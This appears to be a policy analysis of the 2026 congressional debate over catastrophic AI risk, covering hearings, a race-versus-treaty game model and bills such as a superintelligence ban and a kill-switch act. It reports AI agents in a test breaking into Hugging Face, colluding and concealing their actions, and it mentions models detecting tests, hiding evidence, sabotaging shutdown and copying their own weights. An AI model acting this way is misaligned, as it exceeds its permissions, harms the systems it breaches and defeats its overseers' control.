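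On September 9, Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a six-page letter opening a subcommittee investigation of the company. He accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue after it knew the agents were misbehaving. METR had not established when OpenAI found out, and had mainly examined activity from July 7 to 13. Hawley acknowledged the assessment's limits and cited them as a reason to demand documents, noting that METR's team could not query the unreleased model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. In *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026), Kapko reported that Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless" and used recent warnings about existential risk to strengthen his case.

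Democratic Senators Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut also wrote to Altman. OpenAI answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, and that it was strengthening its security.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

On September 8, the same week the letters came, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was quitting after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity. Several Anthropic employees publicly backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

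Dozens of members called for action within days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Van Hollen wanted urgent safety talks with China. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a bill about AI-enabled nuclear and biological threats, and Ted Cruz said he hoped it would gain support. Asked about AI on the television show The View, he said, "This is scary stuff," according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

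Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee that would deal only with AI. Ted Lieu of California and Bill Foster of Illinois, both Democrats, had already discussed a House version with Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, the week before Coxon resigned. Coxon's resignation brought the proposal more attention. Some members privately objected that such a panel would take work from existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance.

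Schumer, now the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of the most advanced models, and said "warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have". Sanders invited members to a briefing on September 16, with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra on the program, Common Dreams reported.

Republican leaders did not share the urgency. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned on CNN that emergency action would mean losing to China, and suggested sitting down with AI executives. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. There was also little time to act, because the House had four legislative days left before the midterm campaign when members came back on September 14.

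### Hawley's "Rogue AI" hearing

The warnings got a formal hearing on September 30, when Hawley's subcommittee met under the title "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, described how people might lose control of AI. He published his spoken statement in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

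AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which are working on automating the rest of their research. If they succeed, they will have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and the people in charge will depend on the AI to explain what it is doing. Meanwhile, it is getting harder to notice when an AI has the wrong goals, because models increasingly know when someone is testing them, researchers learn less than they used to from reading models' written reasoning, and models are becoming better than people at hacking, so they could hide the evidence. He said the Hugging Face agents knew they were going beyond their tasks and went ahead, even though they had apparently scored reasonably well on tests of whether they pursue the goals their developers intend.

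In those five minutes, Kokotajlo spoke of "a recipe for disaster" and of not noticing "until it is too late", but he never used the word "extinction". He proposed milder remedies than a ban. He wanted companies to disclose much more, and he wanted the government to push them to spend less of their computing power on AI research, suggesting a cut from about half to something like 10 percent.

The senators moved the discussion further toward familiar issues. Hawley repeatedly raised product liability, saying that if a company's faulty product hurts people, "the people who made it have to pay for it" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said voluntary measures could not protect critical infrastructure. Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge because a company could stop feeling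 bound by it. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked for more public disclosure, and several senators supported him.

Liability suits an incident like Hugging Face, which had a victim who could sue, but it suits Kokotajlo's scenario badly because a court can award damages only if someone survives to claim them. The threat of paying for small failures might still make companies careful enough to avoid a large one, but only if the small failures come first and somebody notices them, which Kokotajlo doubted. The hearing ended with no agreement on next steps.

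### The emergency that Sanders could not declare

On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one. No vote followed, and his bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September.

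In securitization theory, a presidential emergency is a clear example of an exceptional measure because it unlocks powers that a president does not normally have. Sanders called AI an emergency but asked for an ordinary act of Congress. He may also have been looking ahead to the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and he expects to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions and plans to reintroduce the bill in January. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, described Sanders's political playbook as "centered on human survival".

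Sanders still covered jobs, privacy, children and democracy, but this time extinction was his main concern rather than the last item. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quoted him as saying he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." This precautionary argument requires only that the chance of extinction be real and the losses from waiting be bearable, not that extinction be likely. Most of the disagreement with Republicans is over how much would be lost by waiting.

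### Borrowed numbers and borrowed voices

"I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," Sanders said in December. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent has now appeared in the findings of Sanders's data center bill, at his April panel and in the December speech, where he said Hinton expected the danger within a few decades. The figure is Hinton's judgment, since there are no past cases from which to calculate such a probability. Other percentages in the debate refer to different events, though listeners could easily take them for rival estimates of the same one. Tegmark's "a lot higher than 20%" was about the collapse of civilization. Kokotajlo told senators there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028.

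In August, Sanders wrote to Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, urging them to keep their past commitments on safety. "Stand by your word," he told them, according to Common Dreams. In December, he quoted Amodei saying that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control", and Elon Musk saying that humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports both quotations.

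Sanders quotes these men as authorities on the danger, but he also says that anyone who calls him an alarmist is asking the public to trust "the decency, the honesty, of the multibillionaires" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). These positions are consistent if the quotations are admissions against interest, since one can distrust a person and still believe a confession. But the admissions may not hurt the companies, because a warning that a product may become powerful enough to end the world is also a claim to investors that it is powerful. Coxon's warning is better evidence of sincerity than any chief executive's, because he gave up his equity to make it.

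Members use nuclear comparisons for several purposes. At the April panel, Sanders said that four companies would spend as much in three weeks as the whole Manhattan Project cost. (His figure of almost $700 billion a year works out at about $40 billion every three weeks.) This shows the scale of the investment, but not that AI is as dangerous as a bomb. He closed the panel by saying that countries had worked together on nuclear weapons and could do so again. In his August letter, he quoted the head of the CIA calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Khanna compared AI to nuclear energy, a useful product sold under strict regulation, which points toward licensing rather than a ban. In 2023 Matheny had cited the same industry to warn that accidents hurt sales.

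Comparisons to consumer products and businesses are also becoming common. Tegmark said AI was less regulated than sandwiches, and Casar compared it with "the average food truck" in a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. In December, Sanders said that officials would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick and investigate the maker of a toy that hurt children. Hawley's argument about liability is similar. These comparisons make the danger sound ordinary and the lack of rules sound absurd, and voters can agree with them without believing in superintelligence.

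The incidents are the best evidence members have, but some are stronger than others. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can get out of a test environment, cooperate without permission and conceal what they did. It does not show that they wished anyone harm. Kokotajlo cited it carefully, claiming only that the same behavior in much more capable systems might go unnoticed. In December, Sanders added recent failures in banking, air travel and email, and said they could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". The administration had said that these were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Even if criminals using AI had caused them all, they would be evidence of human misuse, not of machines escaping control. Sanders also gave a more relevant example, saying that Australia's prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent hacked into the country's health care system.

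### What members say they believe

Very few members have said in their own voice that AI might wipe out humanity. Sanders did in December, when he spoke of "a real possibility that AI could escape human control" and endanger humanity's existence, though he gave no probability of his own. Casar made a smaller claim, writing of "potential deadly consequences" and a risk to the lives of Americans.

More often, members report what others believe. Lofgren did so in 2023 when she attributed the belief to "some". In his letter to Altman, Hawley cited researchers who had raised existential concerns, but used his own word, "alarming", for the agents' collusion. Crane raised the subject in a question. Lieu made his warning conditional, telling CNN that if humans cannot turn off AI systems that go rogue, "we might as well just pack up our bags" and wait for the apocalypse on an island. He was arguing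 for his bill requiring an off switch. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat who joined Sanders on the data center moratorium, spoke in March of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", though "existential" may mean little more than very serious there.

Coxon's sentence reported what other people believe. Hubinger restated it in the first person, using "we", and Sanders quoted that version on the Senate floor, according to Yeni Safak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. Reports like these tend to lose their qualifications when people repeat them. In June 2026, a member told colleagues that "all of the experts say" AI is, among other things, "an existential threat to humanity", according to the Congressional Record. That was wrong, since Atkinson had told a House subcommittee otherwise two months earlier.

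### The skeptics' answers

One senior House Democrat, the ranking member of a committee, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who come with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Dismissing such people makes sense as a rule for a busy office, because most people who predict the end of the world are mistaken. But an office that judges the messenger this way would also dismiss a correct warning, and the lawmaker gave Solender no reason to think Coxon's warning was false. The same member supported a select committee, saying it could "do that work for me".

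Cruz and David Sacks, the White House adviser, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes and warn about AI destroying civilization. Taylor Budowich, who runs an advocacy group supporting Trump's AI agenda, called the push for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Whether he coordinated with those groups has no bearing on whether AI can escape control. Cruz was also backing work on a bill about AI-enabled weapons at the time. He seems to take the danger of people misusing AI seriously but distrust those who warn about AI acting by itself.

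Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers, who want more regulation, have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and exploited labor. Attention is scarce in the House, which has four working days left. But the members of Congress who warn loudest about extinction also talk constantly about jobs, children and privacy, as Sanders did in every one of these speeches and articles. Efforts to address present harms were not more successful before extinction became a subject. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly, and AP describes even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies falling apart over the years. In the week after Coxon's warning, the AI-related bill that Johnson planned to bring to the House floor was about data centers.

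## How do lawmakers combine the race and the danger?

Many members of Congress believe both that AI is dangerous and that China is a rival in building it. They disagree about what to do when these beliefs support different policies. Some put the race first, some put the danger first, some deny that the two conflict, and some think there are two races. A member may also change position, as House Speaker Mike Johnson did within about two weeks in September 2026.

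### Losing to China as the greater danger

Johnson put the race first in a CNN interview on September 13, opposing emergency action on AI because it would mean losing to China. He called losing "a threat to every single American", The Straits Times reported. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) quotes his prediction that China "will overlap us".

This argument works even if AI is dangerous, as long as falling behind is worse. It also depends on two claims that Johnson did not defend: that regulation would slow American companies, and that a rival who got ahead would stay ahead.

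On September 29, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke at the White House after President Trump had met the heads of the leading AI companies. In the remarks, which his office published as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he described a balance between AI's benefits, the country's edge over China and the safety of the companies' products. "Safety and innovation are not mutually exclusive pursuits," he said, adding that when innovation continues, "safety innovation continues as well".

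If that is right, Congress loses nothing by waiting, because the companies will make AI safer as they make it better. The executives had just signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to internal controls and outside review. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that a company could stop feeling bound by such a pledge. His objection matters most in a race, when a company that is falling behind has the strongest reason to drop its commitments.

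### Safety as a way to win

At a June 25, 2025, hearing of the House committee on competition with China, Representative Dusty Johnson of South Dakota told the witnesses, "It seems to me that safety and speed are conflicting values." He asked how likely it was that the pursuit of safety would keep the United States from winning, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

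Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, shared the concern but worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, disagreed that there was a trade-off. He compared AI to cars, which more people buy because they have airbags and seat belts, and said that American companies could likewise use safety to win customers from Chinese ones.

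The comparison fits some dangers better than others. A business will quickly drop a chatbot that leaks its files, so the market rewards developers who prevent leaks. It rewards them much less for preventing a loss of control, because a model could sell well for years before it did anything terrible, and most of the victims would not be customers. Even car makers did not put seat belts in every new American vehicle until a federal rule required it.

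Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, made a version of Clark's argument that relies on rules. In October 2026 she said America could lead by building AI systems that are "not only more capable, but safer and more secure", according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. Her plan would require independent safety audits before companies release the most advanced models, and calls for tests of whether a system can modify itself to get around human oversight.

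Cantwell and Speaker Johnson both say that the country can have safety and leadership together. Johnson expects innovation to produce safety, so he is content with voluntary commitments. Cantwell wants safety standards that the government can enforce, which she expects to help the country lead.

### One race against China, another against time

Mark Beall, who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, also testified at the June 2025 hearing. In his opening statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he told members they were probably numb to headlines about the AI race with China and said, "We're not in one AI race with China – we're in two."

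Beall described the first race as one for an economic, military and geopolitical edge, and said the United States should try to win it. He wanted to stop Chinese military researchers from buying and stealing American technology, to spread American AI abroad, and to speed up its use at home through "deregulation and acceleration".

The second race is toward superintelligence, and he described it as "humanity against time and our own creation". He compared it to the Cuban missile crisis and said it "cannot be won – only survived". For this race he suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing and, if the two sides could verify compliance, perhaps a deal.

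Beall's distinction lets a member stay tough on China and still support talks. Others at the hearing did not separate the two races. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. He was assuming that somebody can win the race Beall called unwinnable. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a film clip about machines escaping human control and warned that China was making "an all-out push" for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly any mental task.

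Beall's two races involve the same companies, chips and researchers, so deregulating to win the first would probably speed up the second. The races may merge if AI takes over the work of improving AI, the point at which Brian Mast expected a lead to grow by itself. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, called that step the most likely "point of no return". Beall did not explain how to speed up one race without the other. Lawmakers could let companies sell and use existing kinds of AI freely while restricting the work that leads to superintelligence, but someone would have to decide which work to restrict.

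### A race that nobody can win

Representative Greg Casar declared that "no one can win the AI arms race", referring to the race as a whole. In the same speech he said that if a company built planes that ignored their pilots, the government would ground them. He also replied to the objection that China would carry on regardless. He argued that American safeguards would slow Chinese developers too, because Chinese models benefit from American technology, and that export controls could further limit the spread of dangerous systems. He therefore supports some of the same restrictions as members who want to beat China, but for a different purpose.

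Senator Bernie Sanders, who is sponsoring the superintelligence ban with Casar, put more weight on an agreement when he spoke at the same event, which Common Dreams covered. He said a ban could not "just happen in the United States alone" and urged Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty. He reminded skeptics that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached a nuclear arms agreement despite their very different ideologies, because they understood that nuclear war would be good for neither country.

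Casar said that leading in diplomacy "does not mean waiting around" for an agreement, and that putting up guardrails at home was the best way to show Beijing that the United States was serious. The two sponsors of one bill therefore give somewhat different reasons to expect it to work. A ban helps even without a treaty if Chinese progress depends on American progress, but otherwise it may leave China to continue the race alone.

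### A worked example

A small game with invented numbers can show which beliefs lead to which policies. Two states each decide, once and at the same time, whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both make the same choice, they stay level and each gets 0. In a catastrophe, each state loses 100, no matter who caused it.

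The probability of catastrophe is *p* if both states race, 0.8*p* if only one does, and zero if neither does. The average result for one of the states, "us", is then as follows.

| | They race | They hold back |
|---|---|---|
| We race | −100*p* | 10 − 80*p* |
| We hold back | −10 − 80*p* | 0 |

If they race, racing is better for us when −100*p* is greater than −10 − 80*p*, which means *p* is below 0.5. If they hold back, racing is better for us when 10 − 80*p* is greater than 0, which means *p* is below 0.125. These two thresholds divide the values of *p* into three ranges.

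| Chance of catastrophe if both race | Our best choice | Matching policy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Race, whatever they do | Win |
| Between 0.125 and 0.5 | Do whatever they do | Negotiate a treaty |
| Above 0.5 | Hold back, whatever they do | Stop alone |

In the lowest range, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so game theorists would say it "dominates". Yet both states would do better if neither raced. With *p* at 0.05, each gets −5 when both race and 0 when both hold back. But a state that breaks an agreement to hold back gets 6, so a treaty would need inspectors who could catch cheating and penalties that made it unprofitable.

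The middle range is more promising for diplomacy. With *p* at 0.2, both states get −20 if both race. A state that cheats on a treaty gets −6, compared with 0 if it complies, so neither wants to cheat on a partner who complies. But a state that complies alone gets −26, so a treaty has to reassure each side about the other more than it has to punish cheating. A state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly racing is below 50 percent. That threshold falls to about 22 percent if *p* is 0.15 and rises to about 78 percent if *p* is 0.3.

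Above 0.5, racing is so dangerous that a state does better by stopping, even if the other continues and takes the lead.

These ranges depend heavily on how dangerous a lone racer is. If the risk with one racer is 0.5*p* instead of 0.8*p*, the middle range disappears. Whatever the other side does, racing is better when *p* is below 0.2 and holding back is better when it is above 0.2. This is because our racing now adds 0.5*p* to the risk whether or not they race. In the first version, it added 0.8*p* if they held back but only 0.2*p* if they were already racing, so our better choice could depend on theirs.

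Casar's claim about Chinese dependence on American technology matters here. If American restraint would make a lone Chinese effort much slower and less dangerous, stopping alone makes sense at a much lower level of risk. But stopping alone achieves little without Sanders's treaty if a lone Chinese effort would be almost as dangerous as two competing ones.

How bad it would be to lose matters just as much. If leading were worth 50 and being behind −50, racing would be the best response to either move until *p* reached 0.625, and stopping alone would not be best at any level of risk. When Speaker Johnson calls defeat a threat to every American, he is in effect making the loss larger. Beall's two races can be read as two games, one with a low *p*, in which the country should try to win, and one with a higher *p*, in which it should look for a deal.

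Real governments can also choose many times, change their minds and take steps between racing and stopping, and companies do most of the racing. But the game does help explain why agreeing on the danger may not end the argument. Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent spans the first threshold, so two members could accept it, agree on every payoff, and still disagree about whether to race.

### Would safety rules cost the lead?

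The game leaves out Cantwell's position that a country with safety rules can still be racing. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, takes up the same issue in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. A government that believes this plans to win first and write the rules later. Abiri argues that the plan makes sense only if three assumptions are all true.

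The first is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which used Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper training, published models, and researchers who take their knowledge to new jobs.

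Later estimates are less favorable to Abiri. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood put the Chinese lag at about seven months, and in September Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", without explaining the figure. A gap measured in months still supports Abiri's main point, that countries would be accepting permanent risks for temporary advantages. It also weakens Speaker Johnson's claim, since an American company that fell behind might catch up just as quickly. The exception is the case Leahy worries about, in which AI improves itself so fast that a lead of a few months is enough to settle the race. The argument for speed is strongest in that case, but so is the argument for caution.

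The second assumption is that rules slow companies down enough to matter. Abiri argues that clear rules can help developers by reducing uncertainty, and says that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry but "created Tesla and BYD". He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation deals with the environment. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That is some reason to doubt that rules must be ruinous, but we can't infer much from pollution limits about the competitive effect of delaying an AI model when rivals may be seven months apart.

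Nuclear power is the usual counterexample. In June 2025, Beall said the United States lacks nuclear energy today largely because of a "regulatory overcorrection", and he concluded that modest rules now could prevent excessive ones later. Clark agreed that an accident with no laws in place would bring "really extreme overregulation". Mahnken, by contrast, worried about overregulation driven by present fears. The nuclear case supports both Beall and Mahnken, since it shows that rules can cripple an industry and that a government may write its worst rules in a panic.

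Members often argue about "regulation" as though every kind would slow developers equally. Reporting serious failures takes some staff time, an audit before release might take weeks, and a ban on superintelligence is meant to stop the work. A member can consistently believe that a reporting rule would barely slow developers and that a ban would give up the lead.

The companies' public statements have changed as well. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told senators that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values", according to Abiri. On September 12, 2026 Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. They may believe that a slower race can still be won, or that avoiding an accident has become more important than winning. The next day, Speaker Johnson warned against a sacrifice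 that the three executives had just said they were willing to accept in some form.

The third assumption is that being first makes a country safer even after counting the new dangers it creates. Abiri disagrees, arguing that because capabilities spread, a country that races without safeguards soon faces adversaries with the same tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and in the long run may deploy systems it cannot control. This dispute again depends on the size of *p*. Abiri cites an opposing view from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, who argue that American superiority depends critically on breakthroughs happening in the United States.

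Another reply is that American restraint is pointless if China has none. Mahnken told the June 2025 hearing that he suspected "no parallel conversation" about risk was happening in China. But China does regulate AI. Its 2023 rules for chatbots dropped a proposed licensing requirement but kept security assessments and the registration of algorithms. In September 2026 China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that it reflected private thinking in Xi's government. So Chinese officials do discuss the risk, although the spy chief was worried about the Party's survival, and a government can fear losing control of AI and still try to build it first.

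### Could Washington and Beijing check a deal?

In the middle range of the game, a treaty depends on whether each side can tell what the other is doing. A week before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that top American officials doubt anyone could credibly enforce or verify an AI agreement. Supporters of a deal concede that this is the central problem.

Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, wrote to Trump on September 23, the day before the summit. They asked for talks on testing standards, monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification" of whatever the two sides agree, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked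 Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. They said the talks should not hold up stronger safeguards at home. Even these senators kept some of the race frame, describing cooperation as a way to protect American "safety and leadership in AI".

Like Sanders, they pointed to the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, which included ways to check compliance. Those agreements show that rivals who distrust each other can still make a deal. They are less helpful as a model for checking compliance on AI, because inspectors could count missiles, while a company can copy an AI model onto computers in another country. The data centers that train the largest models are easier to find, but finding one does not reveal what its chips are doing.

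Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, both of California, proposed starting with technical work. According to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*, their bill would remove legal barriers to narrow discussions between American and Chinese safety experts. It would also direct the State Department to negotiate safeguards, including independent audits, incident reporting and ways to verify compliance. The talks would focus on loss of control; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; and major cyberattacks. The bill would give $100 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would develop common tests.

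This approach gives officials a firmer basis for judging whether verification is possible. To protect the interests of members most concerned about competing with China, it would also bar participants from sharing trade secrets, sensitive security information or anything that would help a Chinese developer copy an American model, and the Commerce Department would seek protection against such copying. Liccardo said, "No human wins a race to superintelligence that exceeds human control," describing a race close to Beall's second one. He also said that red lines now could "avoid the need for red phones later", though his bill would also create a hotline for AI emergencies. Cantwell proposed a similar channel in October, modeled on the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

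A hotline requires much less trust than a treaty. Neither government has to prove that it has stopped doing anything, and both benefit if a malfunctioning system is not mistaken for an attack. But a hotline would not change either state's decision to race.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was meanwhile urging Trump to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The two demands are compatible in principle, since the United States limited Soviet access to technology while negotiating over missiles. A chip embargo could also reduce the danger if China violated an agreement. But China may see an embargo as an attempt to lock in an American lead and ask for it to be eased in return for an agreement. Members who want both would then have to decide which to give up.

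At the end of the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They did not agree to a pause. Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because they were behind. In the game, a leader who expects to stay ahead at little risk would reason the same way.

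In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a dinner in New York that Washington would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to consult China on "super intelligence". He hoped the two countries would build a channel for warning each other of risks and compare their standards for testing models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The senators had asked Trump for talks on testing too.

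## Which bills on advanced AI came out of these arguments?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would regulate the most advanced AI models. The bills are still good evidence of what members fear, because each author had to decide which systems to cover and what would trigger government action. The five main proposals differ on both points.

| Proposal | The danger | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
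|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | AI that escapes control and destroys or disempowers humanity | No superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new department has written rules | In committee in both chambers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | A system in use that resists its operators or does great damage | Companies keep the ability to shut systems down and obey emergency orders | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
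| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Catastrophe through weapons, cyberattacks or AI acting alone | Safety plans, outside audits, incident reports | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Officials do not know what the systems can do | Testing by the Energy Department | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
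| Klobuchar–Cruz draft | AI that helps someone build nuclear or biological weapons | A duty to prevent catastrophe, with government testing | No agreed text |

### Banning superintelligence

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Ten thousand chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that total in about 12 days. According to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same chips almost four months.

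Neither number measures what a model can do. As training gets cheaper, a company can build a more capable model and stay under the threshold. Sanders and Casar would therefore let the head of their proposed department adjust the threshold every year, while Hawley and Blumenthal would require Congress to approve any new definition.

The Casar-Sanders bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning an advanced AI system, or deploying one not already released, until the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The pause has no fixed end date, so a president who disliked the department could prolong it by leaving jobs unfilled. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed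 by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The permanent ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also lists the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems. Superintelligence is hypothetical, but the Hugging Face agents have already shown some of these abilities. Depending on how officials tested for them, the ban could restrict models that companies already have.

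Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that permanently dissolves the company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Some individuals would face a ten-year ban from the industry, in addition to the prison terms for reckless violations. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody had built. In the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders again cites scientists in calling AI "an existential threat to humanity".

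Some people inside the companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself, told AP that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", the Los Angeles Times reported. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI campaigns about the same danger, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban because he wanted "a more measured approach".

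### Bills that let AI keep advancing

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23. Moran said at the time that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. Operators would have to be able to cut off users, disable a single ability or shut the whole system down.

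Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that would let the secretary of homeland security order such a step. They include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also count. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the company would carry it out. Defying an order would cost the company up to $20 million a day.

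Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that lawmakers who want kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who can use them, what they shut off and when using them is justified. The Lieu–Moran bill answers the first two questions fairly well. Its answer to the third is weaker, because developers find unintended goals in their models quite often, and a chatbot that flatters its users arguably has one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that he worries about "a sort of false baseline of safety" that companies meet and never exceed. That would be a loss only if companies would otherwise do more, and no law currently requires them to keep an off switch.

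The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The switch also works only on computers the company controls. One trigger is a system getting hold of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a system that had copied its weights elsewhere could keep running after the company shut down the original.

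The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes closer to covering that case. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development, or even internal use, of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". A new under secretary would license outside organizations to assess the companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

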